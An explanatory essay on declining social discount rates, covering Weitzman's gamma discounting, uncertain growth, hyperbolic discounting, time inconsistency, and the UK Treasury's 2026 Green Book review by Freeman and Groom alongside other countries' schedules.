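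If the answers were forecasts, the planner should combine them to get a better forecast. One economist may be badly wrong about future returns, but the errors of 2,160 economists partly cancel out. What matters is then the uncertainty that remains in the combined estimate, and this is much smaller than the spread of the answers. If every forecast is unbiased and independent, the average rate for year t is

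m − ½·s²·t/n,

where n is the number of experts. With Weitzman's figures, the rate for year 100 is about 0.002 percentage points below 4%, so the schedule is practically flat.

Economists read the same journals, so their errors are not independent. Freeman and Groom therefore also calculated the rate assuming that all 2,160 answers contained only as much information as twelve independent ones. Even then, the average rate over 400 years was 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's gamma discounting. The social cost of carbon was about three times as high under gamma discounting as under the twelve-answer assumption.

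If the answers were ethical opinions, asking more people would measure the disagreement more precisely but not reduce it. Weitzman thought much of the disagreement was ethical. Freeman and Groom accept that his method can then be defended, but as one of several ways to settle a dispute. Another is a majority vote, which would choose the median rate and keep it constant.

*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) offers a reason to prefer gamma discounting to a vote. People with high discount rates have almost no interest in the distant future, so gamma discounting leaves decisions about it to the people who do care. This works for someone who is simply impatient, but it is less fair to an economist who answered 7% after thinking hard about the year 2200 and concluding that people then will be rich, or that other investments will help them more. Gamma discounting gives that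 economist's view about 2200 almost no weight.

### Uncertain growth

A planner can also get a falling rate from the Ramsey rule, without a survey and without averaging interest rates. If growth varies randomly from year to year around a known average g, with standard deviation σ, the rule becomes

r = δ + ηg − ½η²σ².

The new term lowers the rate because an extra pound helps people more if they turn out poor than if they turn out rich, so a planner who doesn't know which will happen has a reason to save more. The effect is small for ordinary fluctuations. With δ = 0, η = 2 and American growth averaging 1.8% with a standard deviation of 3.6%, the rate falls from 3.6% to 3.34%. The reduction is also the same at every horizon, as in the yearly coin toss example.

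The rate falls as the time horizon lengthens if years of low growth tend to follow one another, or if nobody knows the long-run average growth rate. Arrow and colleagues report an example of Gollier's in which average growth is either 1% or 3%, with equal probability. With the same δ, η and σ, the Ramsey rule gives about 1.7% for slow growth and 5.7% for fast growth. The certainty-equivalent rate, calculated as in the example with 1% and 7%, starts at about 3.7% and falls to 2% after 300 years.

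This argument seems a better foundation than the survey because it makes clear what is uncertain and why that should affect the rate. How fast the rate falls still depends heavily on judgement. Models fitted to past American growth give only a very gradual decline, while Gollier gets a steeper one by assuming that long-run growth could easily be as low as 1% or as high as 3%. The argument also assumes that the benefits being discounted are certain. In an example with higher risk aversion, van der Ploeg (2020), in *Discounting and Climate Policy*, subtracts 0.74 percentage points for uncertain growth but then adds back 0.49 points for the risk premium, the issue that now separates Nordhaus from Stern.

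Arrow and colleagues, a group of thirteen economists including Nordhaus and Weitzman, found the theoretical case for declining rates compelling. They were more cautious about the estimated rates, which change with the model and the data.

### The resemblance to hyperbolic discounting

Psychologists and economists have long suspected that individuals discount at falling rates too. Someone might choose £100 today over £110 next week, yet choose £110 in 53 weeks over £100 in 52. This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting because it arises when the discount factor follows the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k measures how steep the curve is at the start. Researchers still dispute how common the pattern is. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues found only modest evidence that people's discount rates vary with delay, and the variation they found was too small to matter much economically.

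Weitzman's gamma formula is the generalised hyperbola that George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec proposed in 1992 to describe individual choices. When s equals m, it reduces to 1/(1 + mt). The social discount factor and an impatient person's discount factor can therefore follow the same curve.

The usual explanation for the individual curve is that people are especially drawn to whatever is available now. The social rate can fall without this preference. In the two-rate example, each possible planner discounts at a constant rate, and the social rate falls only because we don't know which planner is right.

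A hyperbolic discount curve does not by itself prove that a person is impulsive. Peter Sozou (1998), in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*, derived hyperbolic discounting from uncertainty about whether a promised reward will still be there. Suppose the reward has a constant chance of disappearing each day, but nobody knows how large that chance is. If that chance follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability that the reward survives to day t is 1/(1 + kt). Weitzman similarly suggested, in a footnote to his 1998 paper, that evolution might have favoured declining rates for reasons like those in his model.

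Someone who discounts for Sozou's reason has no cause to change their mind as time passes. If they wait thirty days and the reward is still there, they have learned that the risk is probably low, so they should discount the next ten days at the low rate they had planned. An impulsive person reaches day thirty, finds the smaller reward is now immediate, and takes it.

### When does a falling rate cause reversals?

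A government can reverse its own plans, as an impulsive person does, if it restarts its discount schedule each time it reviews a project. Suppose the forward rate is 3.5% up to year 30 and 3% after that, as in the first two steps of the UK Treasury's 2003 schedule. A project will cost £100 in year 30 and pay £138 in year 40. Under today's schedule, the rate for the ten years between cost and payment is 3%, so the £138 is worth £138/1.03¹⁰, or £102.68, in year 30, and the project passes. If an official in year 30 restarts the schedule, the rate for those ten years becomes 3.5%. The £138 is then worth only £97.83, and the project fails even though the official has no new information about the project or the economy.

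This is time inconsistency, and any payment between about £134 and £141 would have produced it. The government can avoid the inconsistency by attaching each rate to a calendar year. A schedule written in 2026 would then keep 3% for the years 2056 to 2066, no matter when an official consults it.

But it would be foolish to keep a schedule fixed when new evidence arrives. With possible rates of 1% and 7%, the same project passes if the government has to commit today, because the low rate already has most of the weight by year 30. If capital then earns 7% for thirty years, the government will know that the high rate was the true one and should cancel the project. That would be a good reason to change its mind, and the government might have done better to wait before committing. It would also have no reason to restart the original table, because it would no longer be uncertain about the rate.

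Newell and Pizer recommend regular updates for this reason. Arrow and colleagues agree that revising a schedule after learning new information is consistent, but note that governments may rarely do it. They add that a planner who discounts well-being at a constant δ will not make inconsistent plans just because uncertain growth makes the overall rate fall. Ramsey kept δ constant to avoid this kind of disagreement between generations.

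The problem is harder if the rate falls because people disagree about δ itself. In a society of two people, one with a δ of 1% and the other with a δ of 7%, a planner who gives them equal weight today will use a combined δ that starts at 4% and falls towards 1%, as in the first table. It falls because the impatient person gives almost no weight to the distant future. If next year's planner gives them equal weight again, the combined δ jumps back to 4% and the old plan no longer looks best. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that if a group's members have different constant discount rates, any rule that respects their unanimous preferences and doesn't put one person in charge will be time-inconsistent.

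Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal (2018), in *Time Consistency and Time Invariance in Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that the proof also requires the group to apply the same rule afresh at every date. If the planner instead keeps to the weights that follow from the original plan, the group's choices are consistent over time. In the two-person society, the patient person would then have 99.8% of the influence over δ by year 100. That may be acceptable if the same two people agreed to it at the start, but it is harder to justify to later generations, who may disagree about δ just as much and have as good a claim to equal starting weights as the first planner had.

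## How has the UK government used declining rates, and what changed in 2026?

In 2003 the UK Treasury introduced declining discount rates for public projects, and many other governments later did the same. The rates appear in its manual, *The Green Book*, which departments must follow when they propose significant public spending or new regulations.

Before 2003, departments discounted at a flat 6% a year. The Treasury had based that rate on what capital could earn elsewhere, which is the descriptive approach. The 2003 Green Book took the prescriptive approach and started from the Ramsey rule, which gave 3.5%. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the old 6% had also served as an unofficial allowance for over-optimistic forecasts. From 2003, officials had to correct for optimism separately.

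The sea wall in the earlier example costs £20 million and prevents £100 million of damage fifty years later. At a 6% discount rate, that benefit is worth £5.4 million today, far less than the wall costs. Under the 2003 rates, it is worth £19.7 million, slightly less than the cost.

### How the Treasury arrived at 3.5%

The Treasury added a term, L, to the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%.

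The growth figure, g, was the average growth of British consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. L was an allowance for "catastrophic risk", and it is the hardest of the four numbers to defend. Freeman and Groom (2026) point out in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* that it combined the risks that humanity goes extinct, that individuals die and that a project becomes obsolete, without stating how much each contributed. If all of it were extinction risk, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving another century, compared with about 90% using Stern's figure.

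The 3.5% rate covered the first thirty years. The forward rate then fell to 3% for years 31 to 75, 2.5% for years 76 to 125, 2% for years 126 to 200, 1.5% for years 201 to 300, and 1% after that. The rate declined because of uncertainty about future rates. The size of each step came from models of historical interest rates in the American bond market, the kind of evidence that Newell and Pizer used, which was an odd match for a starting rate based on a judgement about British welfare. In 2018 the Treasury ended the schedule at year 125.

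HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* also required a second calculation for projects with effects more than fifty years away that involved very substantial and practically irreversible transfers of wealth between generations. As a check on the main result, officials repeated the appraisal with δ = 0, in line with Ramsey's view of pure time preference. This lowered the first three rates to 3%, 2.57% and 2.14%.

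### The 2026 review

In 2025 the Treasury reviewed the whole Green Book. Critics had told it that the manual was bad at assessing "transformational" projects, such as a railway large enough to change how a region develops, and some blamed the discount rate. In December it appointed Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, the economists who had questioned Weitzman's use of his survey, to examine the rate. Both had helped to write the Treasury's previous review of discounting, published in 2018. Under HM Treasury's terms of reference, they had full control over their report, and ministers were free to reject its advice.

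Freeman and Groom ran an online survey in January and February 2026. It was open to anyone, but they publicised it mainly to academics, through professional societies, social media and seventy emails to university departments. They also held panels with academic experts and met officials from public bodies that use the Green Book. People chose whether to respond to the survey, so it can't show what the public, or even economists in general, think. Freeman and Groom used it as one piece of evidence, alongside the Ramsey rule, bond yields and the rates that other governments use.

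Their version of the Ramsey rule is

r = 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

They left δ at 0.5%, based on the best available evidence and expert opinion, but conceded that good evidence is scarce. They cut g from 2% to 1.5%, roughly in line with official forecasts and the past fifty years. They raised η from 1 to 1.25, partly because the Green Book already used a similar number, 1.3, to compare richer and poorer people alive today. They wanted to use 1.25 for both discounting and these comparisons, which would make an extra pound count about 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income. The lower g and higher η nearly cancel out, so ηg falls only from 2% to 1.875%.

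The final −0.5% is new and allows for rare disasters such as a very deep recession. Weitzman's argument about climate insurance uses the same idea, but here it lowers the rate for every public project.

Freeman and Groom then rounded 1.875% up to 2%, because their other evidence supported that figure. British government bonds of ten to forty years' maturity were yielding between 1.7% and 2.2% after inflation in June 2026. The descriptive and prescriptive approaches therefore gave almost the same safe rate, after years in which bond yields were much lower. The agreement is a little less impressive because Freeman and Groom consider any disaster term from zero to −1% plausible. With their other values unchanged, the formula could have given any rate from about 1.4% to 2.4%.

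### What the extra 1% is for

Freeman and Groom kept L at 1% but redefined it as a risk premium, like the one Barrage and Nordhaus add, because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well. A new road, for instance, is most useful when there is a lot of traffic.

The size of the risk premium depends on the method. A welfare-based model gave about 0.5%, even with rare disasters included. Market evidence gave 1.9%, because British shares earn about 5 percentage points more than safe assets, the average public project carries 40% to 50% of the risk of shares, and a government can bear risk at a lower cost than private investors can. Survey answers were close to 1%, and Freeman and Groom chose that figure, which brings the total discount rate to 3%.

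The small drop in ηg and the rounding offset each other, so the headline rate falls by exactly the size of the disaster adjustment. Someone who thinks the Treasury should ignore rare disasters would therefore have little reason to lower the rate from 3.5%.

Many of the experts and survey respondents wanted a separate premium for each project. Freeman and Groom agreed that the theory strongly favours this, but they thought Britain lacked good evidence on how risky particular projects are and that the work would be excessive for small ones. They proposed one main exception, for projects that protect society against severe disasters. Preparation for a pandemic, for example, may produce very little for decades and then be extremely valuable when everything else is going wrong. For such projects the premium would be −0.5%, so the rate would start at 1.5%.

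Departments would need the Treasury's consent to use the lower disaster rates. Every department would have a strong incentive to describe its projects as insurance, because a benefit in year 100 is worth more than four times as much under those rates as under the standard ones. Cuts in carbon emissions would be a difficult case. Freeman and Groom note that climate economists have long described them as insurance, but Barrage and Nordhaus give them a positive risk premium, which implies a higher discount rate.

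### A flatter schedule

The review also proposed new long-term rates. The last column of the table shows the present value of a £1 million benefit received in year 100.

| Schedule | Years 1–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | £1 million in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | £32,000 |
| 2003 schedule | 3.5% | 3% | 2.5% | £51,000 |
| 2003 schedule, δ = 0 test | 3% | 2.57% | 2.14% | £77,000 |
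| Recommended, standard projects | 3% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £78,000 |
| Recommended, disaster protection | 1.5% | 1% | 0.75% | £339,000 |

The recommended standard rates are lower than the 2003 rates throughout, but they fall by only 0.75 percentage points by year 76, compared with a full point before. To estimate how steep the decline should be, Freeman and Groom replaced the American interest rates with British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. In the raw data, growth varies too little from year to year, and good and bad spells end too soon, to produce much of a decline. They got a substantial decline only by allowing for regime changes, in which growth stays faster or slower for a long period and nobody knows in advance which.

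This is a weaker foundation than two centuries of data might suggest, because the result depends on how likely one thinks such changes are. The survey gives it some support, since many respondents expected growth to slip from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. With η = 1.25, that slowdown alone would lower the Ramsey rate by about 0.6 points, which is most of the proposed decline. Someone who is sure that growth will slow can therefore accept rates close to these without relying on Weitzman's argument about uncertainty.

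Freeman and Groom did not recommend a discount rate beyond year 125, because small errors in the rate matter too much over such long periods. For example, £1 million in year 300 is worth about £2,600 today at a constant 2%, and half as much at 2.25%. They wanted officials to do a welfare analysis instead, directly estimating how a project would change people's well-being. They recommended the same for nuclear decommissioning and for the largest transformational projects, which may alter economic growth. Stern had made the same point about climate policy. However, officials doing a welfare analysis still have to decide how much people in the far future matter and how rich they are likely to be. The result may be just as sensitive to those choices, though it should be easier to see which one is responsible.

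The critics who prompted the review thought the discount rate was unfair to transformational projects, but Freeman and Groom replied that a standard discount rate is unsuitable for assessing such projects.

### Should officials still test δ = 0?

Freeman and Groom would abolish the second calculation with δ = 0 and all other testing of alternative discount rates. They think a present value should be a single number that reflects the Treasury's best judgement of what counts as social welfare. Officials would show fairness between generations separately, by listing a project's undiscounted costs and benefits over time.

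A single rate makes it harder for a department to choose whichever answer suits it. At a hundred years, the recommended schedule gives almost the same value as the old δ = 0 test, so many projects that once passed only under that test would now pass without it.

But the case for dropping the test seems weak. Freeman and Groom themselves list both zero and 0.5% as plausible values for δ, and they acknowledge that some accounts of welfare require zero. If officials took half a percentage point off each of the recommended standard rates, £1 million in year 100 would be worth £127,000 today instead of £78,000, a difference that a minister who agrees with Ramsey would want to know about. A list of undiscounted benefits is a poor substitute for the test because it leaves out the likelihood that later people will be richer.

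Health would also lose its separate discount rate. The Green Book had discounted health at 1.5%. This rate left out the 2% for rising consumption included in the standard 3.5%, on the argument that a year of healthy life is worth as much to the rich as to the poor. Freeman and Groom would convert health into pounds, let its value rise as incomes grow, and then discount it like everything else. If the value of health rose by 2% a year, discounting it at 3.5% would give almost the same result as the old method. With a 3% rate, the effective rate on health would fall to about 1%.

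### What the Treasury decided

In September 2026, the Treasury announced that it would lower the rate as part of its plans to increase investment (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the 3% headline rate in the Budget on 28 October, and the Treasury updated the Green Book the same day. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They also agreed to review the rate every five years.

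The university's announcement mentions other changes to discounting but does not give the new rates beyond year 30 or identify the three remaining recommendations, so the 3% headline rate does not show that the Treasury adopted the rest of the recommended schedule. If the Treasury cut the rate to 3% for the first thirty years and left the later rates alone, £1 million in year 100 would be worth about £59,000, compared with £78,000 under the full schedule. The headline cut alone would produce less than a third of the increase that Freeman and Groom proposed. The sea wall passes in both cases, with a benefit worth £22.8 million under the headline cut alone and £25.1 million under the full schedule.

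The effect is modest for nearer benefits. A pound in twenty years was worth 50p at 3.5% and is worth 55p at 3%. A lower discount rate also does not give the government more money to spend. If a department's capital budget stays the same, the main effect is to rank projects with distant benefits higher and others lower.

### Reactions

The review kept the discount rate based on social time preference instead of returns to capital, as CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, had recommended in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*. Most respondents to Freeman and Groom's survey also favoured this approach. In August the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries broadly welcomed the review in *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, although the review had not adopted all of the institute's proposals. The most substantial disagreement came from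 the academics who wanted project-specific risk premiums. A single premium of 1% overvalues projects that pay off mainly in good times and undervalues safer ones, as Freeman and Groom accept.

In *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, three directors of York Health Economics Consortium discussed what the cut might mean for NICE, which advises on which treatments the National Health Service should fund. A lower rate would favour prevention and treatments whose benefits last for decades, but NICE sets its own rules. One of the directors, Hayden Holmes, contrasted the Treasury's 3% with the yield of around 5% on five-year government bonds. This comparison makes the new rate look too low because the bond yield includes inflation and the Treasury's rate does not. Freeman and Groom used after-inflation yields of about 2%, which is also their safe rate.

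### Other countries

Norway and Denmark use declining schedules much like Britain's. Norway's rate is 4% for the first forty years, 3% up to year 75 and 2% after that. Denmark cut its rates in 2021 to 3.5% for the first thirty-five years, 2.5% up to year 70 and 1.5% after that. If each rate applies only to the years in its own band, a benefit of 1 million kroner in year 100 is worth about 81,000 kroner today in Denmark, almost twice the 45,000 in Norway.

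France had a declining schedule from 2005, with 4% for the first thirty years and lower rates after that, but it has since put more emphasis on risk. Its 2021 guidance combines a safe rate of 1.2% with a premium that depends on how closely a project's benefits follow the economy. For a project as risky as the economy, the premium is 2% and the total rate is 3.2%. Many of Freeman and Groom's experts wanted this system for Britain.

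Under guidance from 2003, US federal agencies were to appraise regulations at both 3%, based on government bond yields, and 7%, based on the return to private capital. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the two rates with a single rate of 2%, because bond yields had fallen. A benefit of $1 million in a hundred years is worth $138,000 today at 2%, $52,000 at 3% and about $1,200 at 7%. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to restore the 2003 guidance. Bond yields after inflation were much the same then as in November 2023, so the evidence had not changed when the new president ordered the reversal.
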